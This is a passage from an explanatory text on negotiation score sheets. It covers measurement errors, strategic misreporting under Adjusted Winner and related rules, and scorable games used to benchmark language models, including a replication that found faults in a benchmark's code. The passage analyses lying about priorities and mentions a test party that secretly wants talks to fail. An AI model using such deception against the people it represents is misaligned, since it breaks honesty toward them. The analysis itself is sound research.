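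In a further experiment, Wachowicz and Roszkowska combined ranking with some elements of direct scoring. Negotiators ranked a ready-made set of packages and could then improve the resulting sheet step by step. This method produced better sheets, although users had mixed opinions of it. The improvement can't be credited to ranking alone, because users also had more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

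Researchers have built some of these methods into eNego, a system for two-party negotiations. Its users can choose among several ways to express their preferences before the talks, according to *Welcome in eNego negotiation support system*, a University of Economics in Katowice page. Wachowicz and Roszkowska reported in 2018 that, in early eNego experiments, rankings combined with manual adjustment could give more accurate sheets than either points or rankings alone. They also mentioned unpublished classroom experiments in which people who ranked packages without enough help often produced poor sheets.

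### Comparing accuracy across studies

Studies of the musician's exercise use similar names for different measures. The ordinal index described earlier counts whole rankings, but the 2018 comparison checks whether the agent correctly ordered each pair of issues and each pair of options within an issue. The exercise has 31 such pairs. An agent whose only mistake is to put 15 songs above 14 gets one of five rankings wrong (20 per cent), but only one of 31 pairs (3 per cent).

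Fado agents in the circle experiment got about 36 per cent of their rankings wrong, while those in the 2018 comparison got an average of 3.3 pairs wrong, or about 11 per cent. The second group didn't necessarily do better, because the two figures measure errors differently. The share of agents with no ordinal errors is a safer comparison, because a perfect result means the same on both measures. It was 22 per cent in both of the earlier experiments and 23 per cent in the 2018 comparison. But the 2018 data came from exercises run between 2015 and 2017, so some students may be in both sets.

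The cardinal measures also differ. The 2018 comparison adds up the raw differences between the agent's and the principal's option scores, so an error in an issue's weight counts again for nearly every option on that issue. If an agent gives Ms. Sonata's issues 40, 32, 16 and 12 points instead of 32, 32, 20 and 16, but spaces the options within each issue correctly, the earlier index is 16 and the 2018 index is about 34. Comparing the two numbers directly could make one agent seem twice as inaccurate as another who filled in an identical sheet.

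The 2018 average total error for Fado agents using points was 67, or about 4 points for each of the 16 options. The per-option figure is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether the errors would change a decision. A 4-point error on the option of 11 songs may never matter if nobody would agree to so few, but the same error on the eighth concert could lead to a bad deal.

### Carelessness, motivation and difficulty

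Carelessness must explain some of the errors. The bonus has only three options, and a singer would prefer more money to less, yet about a quarter of the agents got simple rankings like this one wrong. But carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because the agents made more mistakes on the songs. The exercise was evidently harder when preferences didn't run in one direction.

Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2018), in *The impact of information processing errors made in negotiation support systems*, conclude that Inspire users relied on mental shortcuts when they prepared their sheets. A shortcut such as "more songs are better" saves effort and is often right, but it fails when the principal has an ideal number in mind. Using such shortcuts falls between carelessness and difficulty, because the agents could have understood the instructions by reading them slowly, but the task made it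 easy to skim them.

The effect of motivation is harder to establish. The students had some reason to try, since their results and effort counted toward a course grade. In one statistical analysis of Inspire users' thinking styles, approach to conflict and negotiation goals, only the goals were directly related to accuracy. However, Wachowicz and Roszkowska wrote in 2018 that the evidence then available didn't support firm conclusions about motives and goals. The relationship also doesn't prove that giving agents different goals would make them more accurate. A few agents may have misstated the priorities on purpose, but this is unlikely to explain most of the errors, because agents needed accurate sheets to judge their own offers.

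An experiment could separate these causes by paying some agents for accurate sheets and giving others a clearer description that lists the issues in the same order as the form. Lack of effort would be the main problem if payment helped more, but if the clearer description did, it would make sense to redesign the form before blaming the agents.

Some remedies are easy enough to try anyway. The form should list the issues in the same order as the instructions. The program could turn the agent's points back into bars and display them beside the principal's, so that a bonus bar of the wrong height is easy to spot. It could also have the agent confirm any unusual pattern, such as a best option in the middle of the range, before accepting the sheet. If the principal knows the exact points, she should give them to the agent. In the earlier Inspire experiment, agents who had the numbers and used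 the program's analytical tools got significantly better results than agents without the tools, but the tools didn't help agents who had only words and pictures.

The figures for students may not apply to professional agents. An experienced recording-contract lawyer would probably remember that her client hates long tours, and she has more to lose than part of a course grade. But real clients rarely describe every issue clearly, and they may change their minds halfway through. The students also had to interpret Ms. Sonata's wishes without asking her questions, whereas a real agent could read the finished sheet back to her and ask whether she would play an eighth concert for half a per cent more in royalties and another $50,000.

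## Misreporting priorities to gain an advantage

An agent like Ms. Sonata's gains nothing by lying on a sheet that nobody else sees. Lying can help once somebody else acts on the points, such as a mediator choosing a package or an opponent deciding what to offer. A party can then gain by overstating its acceptance threshold, but even a party that reports its threshold honestly can gain by misstating its priorities.

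### Adjusted Winner

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised Adjusted Winner for two people who have to divide several items. Each person allocates 100 points among the items, and the points settle everything:

1. Each item goes to the person who gave it more points.
2. Each person's score is the sum of the points he or she gave to the items won.
3. If the scores differ, the person with the higher score hands over items, or parts of items, until the scores are equal.

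In step 3, the items go in a fixed order, beginning with the one for which the giver's points are the smallest multiple of the receiver's. This keeps down what the giver loses for each point the receiver gains. Samer, Pacuit and Parikh (2005), in *Some Results on Adjusted Winner*, give an example in which Ann allocates 10, 65 and 25 points to three items, and Bob allocates 7, 43 and 50. Ann wins the first two items and scores 75, while Bob wins the third and scores 50. Ann's points are 1.43 times Bob's on the first item and 1.51 times his on the second, so she hands over the first. She still leads by 65 to 57, so she also has to give up part of the second. If she keeps a share p of it, the scores are equal when

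65p = 57 + 43 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 0.926, and both of them score 60.2.

If both people are honest, the result is efficient and neither would want to swap shares. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, prove that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that splits at most one item and always produces an efficient division with equal scores. But equal scores are fair only if one person's point is worth as much as the other's.

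In a negotiation, the items are issues, and winning an issue means getting one's best option on it. In the wind farm negotiation, the developer would win the turbines and score 60, and the residents would win the payment and the hours and score 80. The residents then have to give something back. If they concede on hours, both sides score 68 when the hours have moved four-fifths of the way from short to medium.

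Aziz and colleagues also mention an analysis that found the Camp David agreement between Israel and Egypt to be very close to what Adjusted Winner would have predicted. But the analysts had to estimate both countries' points themselves, so neither government had a chance to misreport its priorities.

### What a lie is worth

Suppose Ann and Bob inherit a cottage and a boat, which they can share by dividing up the weeks of the year. Ann values the cottage at 70 points and the boat at 30. Bob values them at 50 each. If both report these values honestly, Ann wins the cottage and Bob wins the boat. Ann then gives Bob a sixth of her time at the cottage, and each scores 58.3 points.

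Now suppose Ann knows Bob's points and reports 51 for the cottage and 49 for the boat. She still wins the cottage, but she appears to have gained hardly more than Bob, so she has to give up only about 1 per cent of it. Her share is worth 69.3 points by her true values. Her lie understates how much she wants the cottage, whereas one might expect a greedy person to overstate it.

Bob can use the same trick. If he expects Ann to report 70 and 30 honestly, he can report 69 and 31. He still wins the boat, but he seems to care so little about it that Ann has to give him 28 per cent of the cottage as well. This table shows what they get by their true values, with Ann's score first:

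| | Bob reports 50 and 50 (honest) | Bob reports 69 and 31 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann reports 70 and 30 (honest)** | 58.3 and 58.3 | 50.4 and 64.0 |
| **Ann reports 51 and 49** | 69.3 and 50.5 | 41.7 and 41.7 |

If both lie, Bob wins most of the cottage and Ann wins the boat, which is the reverse of how the items should have been divided, and each ends up with 41.7. The table also shows that the best reply to a lie is to tell the truth. If Ann knew Bob was going to report 69, she would do better to report honestly and get 50.4.

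Samer and colleagues give Brams and Taylor's general rule for two items and whole-number points. If the other person gives an item x points, where x is at least 50, the best report is x + 1 for someone who values that item at more than x, and x − 1 for someone who values it at less. The best report is therefore as close as possible to the other person's without changing who wins each item.

Gaining an advantage by misreporting takes good information about what the other person will report. Samer and colleagues describe two people dividing a Matisse and a Picasso. Ann values the Matisse at 75 points and the Picasso at 25, and Bob values them the other way round. If both report honestly, each gets their favourite painting, worth 75 points to them. If only Ann lies, reporting 26 for the Matisse and 74 for the Picasso, she gets the Matisse and about a third of the Picasso, worth about 83 points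 to her. But if Bob also lies, reporting 74 for the Matisse and 26 for the Picasso, each gets the painting they like less, worth 25 points to them.

Under Adjusted Winner, an honest person gets at least 50 points whatever the other person does. The procedure always produces a division that is efficient and gives both people equal scores, according to their reports. Splitting every item in half would give each person 50, so an efficient division with equal scores can't give them less. This minimum also applies to an honest person's true score, which is the same as their reported score. Samer and colleagues conclude that honesty is the only safe policy, though it may not always be the best one.

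A cautious liar can still do better than an honest person. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to report 50 or 60 for the cottage. If she reports 51, she gets 69.3 if he reports 50 but only 36.9 if he reports 60, which is worse on average than telling the truth. If she reports 61, she gets 63.1 or 57.9, compared with 58.3 or 53.8 if she is honest. Keeping the sheets confidential therefore makes large lies risky but leaves a reason to tell smaller ones.

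### When both sides know the game

If Ann and Bob know each other's true values and each tries to outguess the other, they may never settle on a pair of reports. Aziz and colleagues prove that Adjusted Winner doesn't always have an exact equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports that neither person could gain by changing alone. When the two reports differ, someone can usually gain by moving their report a little closer to the other person's. When the reports are identical, the outcome depends on how the procedure breaks ties, and someone may gain by moving their report slightly away.

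The gains from these last adjustments can be arbitrarily small. For any positive margin, there is a pair of reports from which neither person could gain more than that margin by reporting differently. In one such pair, Ann tells the truth and Bob copies her points, with tiny changes so that the items change hands in the order he prefers.

Exact equilibria do exist if one person can choose the order of tied items. Suppose Bob has this right, and he and Ann both report 70 and 30. He takes the whole boat and two-sevenths of the cottage, which are worth 64.3 points to him, while Ann gets exactly 50. Their combined score is 114.3, only slightly less than the 116.7 from two honest reports.

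Aziz and colleagues show that with this tie-breaking rule, every equilibrium is efficient by the parties' true values and gives them at least three-quarters of the combined score they would get if both were honest. In the proof, V is the score each party would get if both were honest. Since the equilibrium is efficient, at least one party must get V or more. The other gets at least 50, because honesty would guarantee that much, and 50 is at least half of V because V can't exceed 100. Together they get at least 1.5V, compared with 2V when both are honest.

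When the two want different things, misreporting can reduce their combined points by close to a quarter. Suppose Ann cares almost entirely about the cottage and Bob almost entirely about the boat. If both are honest, each gets nearly 100 points. If Ann pretends to share Bob's priorities and has the right to break ties, she can take the whole cottage and almost half the boat. She gains very little from the boat, but Bob loses nearly half his points, so their total falls from nearly 200 to about 150.

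Lying can even raise the combined score. If Bob honestly reports 50 and 50 and Ann copies him and breaks the tie, she gets the whole cottage and he gets the whole boat. That is worth 70 to her and 50 to him, or 120 in total. The total rises because Ann no longer has to give part of the cottage to Bob, who values it less, but he ends up worse off than if she had reported honestly.

All these results assume that the parties know each other's preferences. Aziz and colleagues leave the more realistic case, in which the parties don't, for future research.

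In a laboratory experiment, pairs of people used Adjusted Winner to divide two goods. Each person knew only their own exact values. Some pairs knew they preferred the same good, some knew they preferred different goods, and others knew nothing about each other's preferences.

When both participants preferred the same good, their decisions became more efficient over time, but only a third of the outcomes left neither person envious of the other's share. An honest report guarantees at least half the points, so the envious participants must have misreported their values and done worse as a result. Participants who knew nothing about the other person's preferences also distorted their reports heavily, yet twice as many of their outcomes were free of envy.

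People who knew that they preferred different goods misrepresented their values dramatically, but the results were close to the best possible. The paintings example suggests why. If Ann lowers the Matisse from 75 to 51 and Bob does the same with the Picasso, each still gets their favourite painting. They would have to lie by more than this to end up with the wrong paintings.

People seem to like procedures of this kind even though they can manipulate them. Schneider and Krämer, in *The Limitations of Fair Division*, compared two similar procedures with the old rule that one person divides and the other chooses. Participants largely preferred a procedure called adjusted Knaster. But the two procedures did better than the old rule only when participants could not renegotiate the results afterwards.

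### A duller rule with less to gain from lying

Brams and Taylor also considered a simpler rule, *proportional allocation*, which splits every item in proportion to the two people's points. Ann put 70 points on the cottage and Bob put 50, so she would get 58 per cent of it. She would get 37.5 per cent of the boat, on which she put 30 points and he put 50. Each person's total share would be worth 52.1 points by their own valuation.

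Ann now gains almost nothing by lying. If Bob reports 50 and 50, her best report is about 71 and 29, which raises her score by less than a hundredth of a point. Under Adjusted Winner, her best lie raised it by 11 points.

But this protection lowers honest people's scores from 58.3 to 52.1, because the rule splits both items even though Ann would happily give up her share of the boat for more time at the cottage. In Samer and colleagues' example with three items, the scores fall from 60.2 to 53.3. The rule also requires every item to be divisible, which is easy with weeks at a cottage but awkward with paintings.

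### What the fixed total prevents

A fixed total prevents a party from exaggerating how much it cares on every issue at once. If the residents add 20 points to the turbines, they have to take 20 away from the payment and the hours, and they may get less of what they really want.

But the fixed total applies only to the issue weights. A party can leave its weights alone and lie about the options in between. Suppose a mediator uses the Nash rule, with thresholds of 55 for the developer and 50 for the residents. If the residents are honest, she picks 12 turbines, a high payment and medium hours, which is worth 65 to them. Now suppose they keep their weights at 20, 50 and 30, but lower their score for medium hours from 15 to 9 and for a medium payment from 30 to 27. Here are the products of the two sides' gains for the three leading packages:

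| Package | Residents honest | Residents understate the middle options |
|---|---|---|
| 12 turbines, high payment, medium hours | 225 | 135 |
| 12 turbines, medium payment, short hours | 200 | 140 |
| 12 turbines, high payment, short hours | 150 | 150 |

The mediator now picks the last package, which is worth 80 to the residents and only 60 to the developer. The residents have gained 15 points by changing two numbers by a total of 9, and their weights still add up to 100. She would struggle to tell this lie from a sincere dislike of compromise.

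She could prevent this kind of lie by requiring everyone to space their scores for the options evenly, but that would also distort honest sheets like the developer's, where the scores for turbines are unevenly spaced.

### Why people put everything on one issue

Suppose that instead of searching for a package, the mediator moves each issue in a party's favour by an amount proportional to the points the party gives it. If vₖ is what a full move on issue k is worth to the residents, aₖ is the points they give it, and c is a constant, they gain

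c × (v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ)

Each extra point is worth 50c to them on the payment, 30c on the hours, and 20c on the turbines, so they should put all 100 points on the payment. They should do the same even if the payment were worth only slightly more to them than the hours, so the mediator would learn from the points only which issue matters most to them.

According to *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016), the economist Dennis Mueller explained in the 1970s why ordinary point voting almost always has this effect. The effect depends on each additional point being worth as much as the one before. If the residents could get the whole high payment with 60 points, they would put the other 40 elsewhere.

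A related problem arises when each issue goes entirely to whoever gives it more points. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2009), in *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict*, tested this rule on students in Barcelona. Two people with opposite wishes each distributed six votes, and ties were settled by chance. With two issues, someone who outvotes the other person on one issue must lose the other, since both people have the same number of votes. Each person can therefore do no better than put all six votes on the issue they value more.

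The students soon worked this out. Over the first 15 of 50 rounds, the share who played this strategy rose from 47 to 83 per cent. Some matched their votes to their values at first and later stopped. Those who cared much more about one issue concentrated their votes from the start, and most of the learning was among those who valued the two issues more equally.

With more issues, the best strategy is less extreme. Someone who values three issues at 300, 200 and 100 should cast 4, 2 and 0 votes instead of the honest 3, 2 and 1. With six issues, even people with the most lopsided preferences should spread their votes a little, because their opponent probably has a different favourite. These strategies are harder to find, and at most 48 per cent of the students used the best one in any three-issue round.

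Yet all this exaggeration did surprisingly little damage. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer scored the results on a scale where 0 means deciding every issue by chance and 100 means the highest possible combined value:

| | 2 issues | 3 issues | 6 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the students achieved | 80 | 87 | 90 |
| What perfect strategists would have achieved | 81 | 97 | 98 |
| Random votes, but never fewer on a more valued issue | 71 | 74 | 75 |

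The last row suggests that this is because people who exaggerate usually still give the most votes to the issue they value most. Only 4 per cent of the students' decisions broke this order, and keeping to it was enough to capture most of the gains in this experiment.

This is only limited reassurance for wind-farm negotiators. The experimenters drew each person's values at random, so opponents often had different favourites, and each issue had only two possible outcomes. A mediator choosing between a medium and a high payment needs to know how much more the residents care about the payment than about the hours, and the exaggerated points would mislead her. The share of the students' outcomes that were efficient also fell from 94 per cent with two issues to 67 per cent with six.

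### Square-root influence

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser found a way to stop people from putting all their points on one issue. Under their rule, a person's influence on an issue is the square root of the points they put on it. Four times as many points give only twice as much influence, so each point added to the same issue has less effect than the one before.

The residents' gain is now

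c × (v₁√a₁ + v₂√a₂ + … + vₙ√aₙ)

An extra point on issue k adds c × vₖ / (2√aₖ), which shrinks as points accumulate. The residents should keep moving points to wherever the next one adds most, until it adds the same amount on every issue. At that point √aₖ is proportional to vₖ, so their influence on each issue is proportional to how much they care about it.

The points themselves aren't in that proportion. With 100 points to spend, the best allocation is

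aₖ = 100 × vₖ² / (v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)

For the residents, with values of 20, 50 and 30, this gives about 11 points to the turbines, 66 to the payment and 24 to the hours. The square roots, 3.2, 8.1 and 4.9, are in the ratio of 20 to 50 to 30. The mediator should therefore treat the square roots, not the points, as the residents' priorities, as with the credits in a quadratic survey.

The square root is the only power of the points that makes influence proportional to vₖ. If influence were equal to the points raised to a power p between 0 and 1, the best allocation would make influence proportional to vₖ raised to the power p / (1 − p). That exponent is 1 only when p is one-half. With p at 0.8, it is 4, and the residents would seek almost eight times as much influence on the payment as on the hours. As p gets closer to 1, they would put nearly all their points on the payment.

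Tideman and Plassmann explain how Hylland and Zeckhauser's full procedure would work for public spending. The government proposes an amount of each public good, such as parks or roads, and citizens spend points to push each amount up or down. The government adds up the pushes and revises its proposal. This continues until the pushes cancel out and nobody wants to spend their points differently.

The calculation assumes that each further step on an issue is worth the same as the last. This is reasonable for one citizen among thousands, who can change the parks budget only slightly, but in a negotiation between two parties, each side can move an issue a long way. The developer values the move from 6 turbines to 9 twice as much as the move from 9 to 12, and once it has 12, more influence is useless. The calculation also assumes that the options are continuous, but the wind farm has only three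 possible sizes.

Several decisions must take place at the same time, so that people have other uses for their points, and each person must take everyone else's points as given. This last assumption rules out alliances. Suppose one villager cares only about the payment and another only about the hours. Alone, each would spend 100 points on one issue and have an influence of √100, or 10. If they agree to pretend they care equally about both issues, and each spends 50 points on the payment and 50 on the hours, their combined influence on each issue is 2 × √50, or about 14.1.

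A mediator also can't make people honest by taking the square roots of their points before using the Nash rule. The proof applies only if influence moves each issue directly. The Nash rule selects a whole package instead, and the residents would still gain by understating the middle options.

### Many decisions at once

Suppose two departments share a meeting room and disagree about who should have it each afternoon. Each department needs it badly on about half the days and only slightly on the others. If the company asks each department every day how badly it needs the room, both will always say "badly". But if each department can say this on only 50 days out of 100, a false claim uses up one that it may need on a more important day.

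*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) describes a way to limit misreporting by linking many copies of the same decision. Each party has to report strong and weak preferences as often as it would be expected to have them. Parties then do best by being as truthful as this quota allows, and as the number of decisions grows, the loss from dishonesty becomes negligible in every equilibrium. The method needs no payments and no comparison of one party's points with the other's, and Jackson and Sonnenschein show that groups can't manipulate it by acting together.

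In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) loosen the 2007 paper's definition of approximate honesty, which was slightly too strict for the proof. The theorem holds under the new definition, and the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

With only a few decisions, the ration forces people to misreport their preferences. Suppose a department has to report one strong and one weak preference over two days. Half the time, it will feel the same way about both days and have to misreport one of them, so on average a quarter of its reports will be false even if it is as honest as possible. The figure falls to about 19 per cent with four days and about 4 per cent with 100, because the split between strong and weak preferences tends to be closer to even over more days.

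A fixed budget of 100 points resembles such a ration, but the wind-farm parties have only three issues, and each is a different kind of decision. Nobody knows how often residents in general care more about the payment than about the hours, so the mediator has no basis for setting the ration. If she told every residents' group to give its issues 50, 30 and 20 points in some order, a group with true weights of 80, 10 and 10 would have to misreport them.

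The issues also have to be independent of one another. For example, a department with a big project will need the room badly for weeks, and a ration based on its usual needs will run out early. The method would suit two firms that settle dozens of similar small disputes a year better than a developer and a village that expect to negotiate once.

Where it does fit, a fairly simple version may be enough. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer report that Dirk Engelmann and Veronika Grimm tested the idea and achieved nearly all the possible gains by limiting how often people could declare a strong preference. They add that this design is complex and relies heavily on knowing in advance how preferences are distributed.

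### Pretending to care

Negotiators can gain from false priorities even without a formula. A common trick is to pretend to care about an issue and then concede it in return for something they do want. Suppose the developer and the residents both want the turbines painted pale grey. The developer says it would much prefer white, then agrees to grey on the condition that the residents accept medium working hours instead of short ones. The residents lose 15 points in exchange for a colour the developer wanted anyway.

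Kathleen O'Connor and Peter Carnevale studied this trick in 1997 and called it "a nasty but effective negotiation strategy" in their paper's title. It works because people tend to assume that the other side wants the opposite of what they themselves want, so a false demand for white paint seems natural.

Score sheets make the trick a little harder. To keep up the pretence with a mediator, a developer has to move some of its 100 points to the colour from issues it cares about. The more points it moves to make the pretence convincing, the weaker its real priorities look. But if it shows its sheet to the residents instead, the numbers may make the lie more believable.

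A party that misreports its priorities may also get what it claimed to want instead of what it wants. Suppose the residents pretend to care intensely about the turbines, hoping that the developer will pay them a lot to accept 12. They report weights of 40 for the turbines, 35 for the payment and 25 for the hours, instead of their true weights of 20, 50 and 30. The mediator recalculates their threshold, which falls to 45, and applies the Nash rule. She picks the middle option on every issue, which cuts the farm to 9 turbines but doesn't give the residents more money.

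The residents get 60 points by their true weights, instead of the 65 they would have got by reporting honestly. The developer also loses 5 points. In face-to-face talks, the residents could have dropped the demand once the developer started to give way on turbines. They can't do this with a sealed sheet, so feigning interest is riskier with a mediator who takes the points literally.

### Lies within a group

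A party made up of many people has the same problem among its members. The residents' group could average its members' points to reduce random errors, but a member who knows this can exaggerate to pull the average her way. Suppose ten villagers fill in sheets and the average weight for the payment is 50, with one villager reporting her true weight of 70. If she reports 100 instead, the average rises to 53. Someone who wants a lower weight can report zero. If everyone does this, the average shows how many members want a higher weight but not how strongly they feel.

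Using the median (middle) report on each issue removes this temptation, because a villager whose figure is already above the median can't raise the median by going higher. But the medians for the three issues usually won't add up to 100, and rescaling them creates another way to gain by misreporting. If her figure for hours is the median, she can lower it to increase the payment's share of the total.

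Groups that vote face a similar trade-off between letting people express their preferences and keeping them honest. Nitzan, Paroush and Lampert (1980), in *Preference expression and misrepresentation in points voting schemes*, compared five rules for choosing a single winner, from free allocation of points through rankings and single votes to a kind of dictatorship. Rules that let voters express more tended to be less resistant to misreporting. Nitzan (1985), in *The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation*, later found that free allocation of points was more open to strategic manipulation than rankings or single votes only when there were few enough voters. A residents' committee of five or six people may well be that small.

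More recent work on groups suggests that the cause of a disagreement matters more than the number of points available. Game theorists showed in 2021 that members who all want the same result and differ only in what they know can safely choose how much weight to give their own votes. In equilibrium, better-informed members choose more weight, and the group makes full use of what everyone knows. Earlier work found that when members want different things, letting them allocate votes doesn't change the equilibrium outcomes.

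The residents' group could therefore let members choose their own weights when it estimates its chance of winning the public inquiry, since everyone benefits from an accurate estimate. A retired planning lawyer could claim more weight, and the others would have little reason to object. The group should be more careful about letting members choose their own issue weights. The villagers who live beside the construction road and those who hope to use the village fund want different things, and each could gain by exaggerating how much their issue matters to them.

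## Score sheets in negotiation exercises and tests of language models

People can misjudge their priorities, describe them badly or lie about them. The organiser of an exercise can avoid these problems by assigning each player's priorities. In a *scorable game*, each player receives a secret score sheet and an acceptance threshold. Teachers have used such games since the 1980s. More recently, researchers have used them to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

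### Games with assigned scores

*Scorable Games* (1985), by the MIT planning professor Lawrence Susskind, describes Harborco, a game in which six parties negotiate over a new deepwater port. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the port company can get the licence it needs only with the support of at least four of the other five parties, which are environmentalists, trade unions, rival ports, a federal department and the state governor. When several groups play at once, some reach agreement, but very few get all six parties to agree.

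Every group has the same score sheets, so an instructor can compare their results. If one union representative finishes with 70 points and another with 50, the difference must come from the negotiation, because both wanted the same things. The score sheets also make it possible to measure the effect of bluffing. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that players who reveal their true interests don't necessarily do better than those who keep quiet or bluff, which would be hard to establish without knowing those interests.

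Researchers like this control for the same reason. In the Program on Negotiation's *The Value of Using Scorable Simulations in Negotiation Training*, the Harvard professor James Sebenius says that in good laboratory work "you have to tie things down, vary something and see what happens".

The drawback of this control is that nobody has to work out what they want or where their threshold lies. Susskind says on his blog, The Consensus Building Approach (2012), that designers often draw on real negotiations and interview people who took part in them. But the designer still decides how many points those people's attitudes are worth, and players can't change numbers they find odd.

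Scores can also distort how people negotiate. Kessely Hong, a Harvard lecturer quoted in the Program on Negotiation's article, warns that students whose grades depend on points may neglect trust and relationships. They may also reveal everything at once and be unrealistically generous, to protect each other's grades. Sebenius observes that the best negotiators refuse to accept a problem as someone first presents it, and may add parties or redefine the issues. In a scorable game, a new option that a player invents has no score.

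Susskind doesn't grade students on their outcomes, and he thinks most of them bargain hard anyway. He saw little effect when he paid students in disruptive roles. He concedes that hardly any controlled experiments have compared these games with other ways of teaching negotiation.

### A six-party test for language models

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, adapted one of Susskind's exercises to test language models. In one version, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It negotiates with the ministry that would help pay for it, an environmental group, a union, the neighbouring cities and the city's governor. The five issues have 4, 3, 3, 5 and 4 options, giving 720 possible packages. Each party's favourite package scores 100. A package passes if it is acceptable to at least five parties, including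 Eventix and the ministry, which both have a veto.

In the basic test, the same model plays all six parties. When it speaks for a party, it sees only that party's sheet and threshold, and is told to keep the numbers secret. After 24 turns, Eventix proposes a final package. The researchers' program then compares each party's score for the package with that party's threshold, without a vote.

GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, proposed a passing package in 81 per cent of games and one acceptable to all six parties in 33 per cent. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, did so in 20 and 8 per cent. GPT-3.5 had trouble with arithmetic, and 19 per cent of its proposals scored below the proposing party's own threshold, compared with 1.4 per cent for GPT-4. Both models are now long out of date.

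GPT-4's success depended heavily on its instructions. The researchers tried six versions, each asking it to think through different steps before speaking, and its success rate ranged from 15 to 81 per cent. They then tested the other models with the version that worked best for GPT-4.

Before the talks began, the models also had to guess the other parties' favourite options. GPT-4 got 61 per cent right and GPT-3.5 got 42 per cent, using only the role descriptions and their own party's score sheet. They could do this because the designers had given the parties preferences that suited their roles. The environmental group, for instance, cares only about the environment and the location of the buildings. Real people are less predictable. Someone guessing from stereotypes would probably assume that a village facing a wind farm cares more about the turbines than about the money, and could be wrong.

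### Which packages count as acceptable

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the test with more models and examined the original code. They found that the original paper required a score to "exceed" a party's threshold, but the code also accepted a score equal to it. Eventix's instructions promised it 10 bonus points if all the other parties agreed, but the code lowered its threshold by 10 points whether they agreed or not.

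Eventix's threshold is 55. This table shows how it would respond to three packages under the different rules:

| Package | Eventix's score | Must exceed 55 | At least 55 | At least 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1.5bn grant, limited offshore building, improved environment, £200m for other cities, half of jobs for union | 57 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| £1bn grant, limited offshore building, improved environment, £200m for other cities, no union preference | 55 | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
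| £1.5bn grant, onshore building only, improved environment, £200m for other cities, half of jobs for union | 49 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

The second package is the ministry's ideal, worth 100 points to it. The third comes from a published transcript in which the model playing Eventix calculated that the package was worth only 49 points, but could reach 59 if the others agreed. The ministry, the environmental group and the neighbouring cities would accept all three packages, so Eventix's veto could easily decide whether the model succeeds.

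If scores must exceed the thresholds, 77 of the 720 packages are acceptable to both Eventix and the ministry, whose threshold is 65. If scores only have to reach the thresholds, the number rises to 89, or to 145 if Eventix's threshold also drops to 45. The other four parties rule out some of these packages, but the looser rules still give a model more ways to succeed.

In tests by Abdelnabi and colleagues, GPT-4 succeeded in 81 per cent of games when 55 packages were acceptable. Its success rate fell to 65 per cent when the researchers changed the thresholds so that only 30 packages were acceptable, and to 30 per cent when only 17 were. The model had not become worse at negotiating, so a success rate means little unless the researchers also report how many packages were acceptable.

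Carrasco Pollo and colleagues kept the "at least" rule but removed the 10-point reduction. They also fixed two other faults in the original code. If Eventix failed to make a valid final proposal, the code used its last valid one instead, which inflated the results. If a model put its private notes in the wrong format, the code showed them to the other parties. Fixing this second fault lowered the success of four of the six affected models and raised it for the other two, though some of these changes may be due to chance.

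### Rankings that change with the game

Abdelnabi and colleagues had tested only GPT-4 on all their games, so Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran three more models on them. They also wrote a simple program that doesn't use language at all. Each party takes the last proposal and improves it for itself, one issue at a time in random order, until the package reaches its threshold. The table shows the percentage of games that ended with a passing package:

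| Game | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 55 | 80 | 85 | 63 |
| Original with new names | 86 | 55 | 60 | 95 | – |
| New game 1 | 65 | 35 | 25 | 80 | 79 |
| New game 2 | 70 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 68 |
| New game 3 | 86 | 55 | 0 | 80 | 83 |

Mistral-Small did much better than GPT-4o mini in the original game, but failed every time in new game 3, where GPT-4o mini succeeded in more than half its attempts. This reversal can't be due to the number of acceptable packages, which was between 55 and 57 in every game. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the test doesn't support a general ranking of models.

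Each model played each game only 20 times, so some reversals may be due to chance. Mistral-Small led Qwen in new game 2 by only eight successes to six. But its fall from 16 successes in the original game to none in new game 3 is far too large to be chance.

The comparison also depended on the instructions. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried 16 versions of them in the original game, and GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5 to 65 per cent, while Qwen's stayed between 80 and 95. The gap between the two models could therefore look small or very large, depending on which version a researcher picked. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the replication as a warning about comparing results across studies, and runs its own test on two models instead of one.

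The simple program found a package acceptable to all six parties more often than GPT-4 in all four games it played. In new game 1, the rates were 70 per cent for the program and 10 per cent for GPT-4. The program can't persuade anyone, but it always adds up the scores correctly and keeps searching. Much of what the test measures is therefore arithmetic and search. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues point out that such a program misses much of what makes human negotiation difficult, including deception and holding back information.

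The original game has also become too easy for some models. In the replication, two smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, passed in 90 and 95 per cent of games.

### Votes, thresholds and trust

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) have the parties vote on each proposal instead of checking a final one against the thresholds. Five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible packages, and a package needs four votes to pass. One party secretly wants the talks to fail. Only 7 to 10 of the packages, less than 1 per cent, are acceptable to all four of the others.

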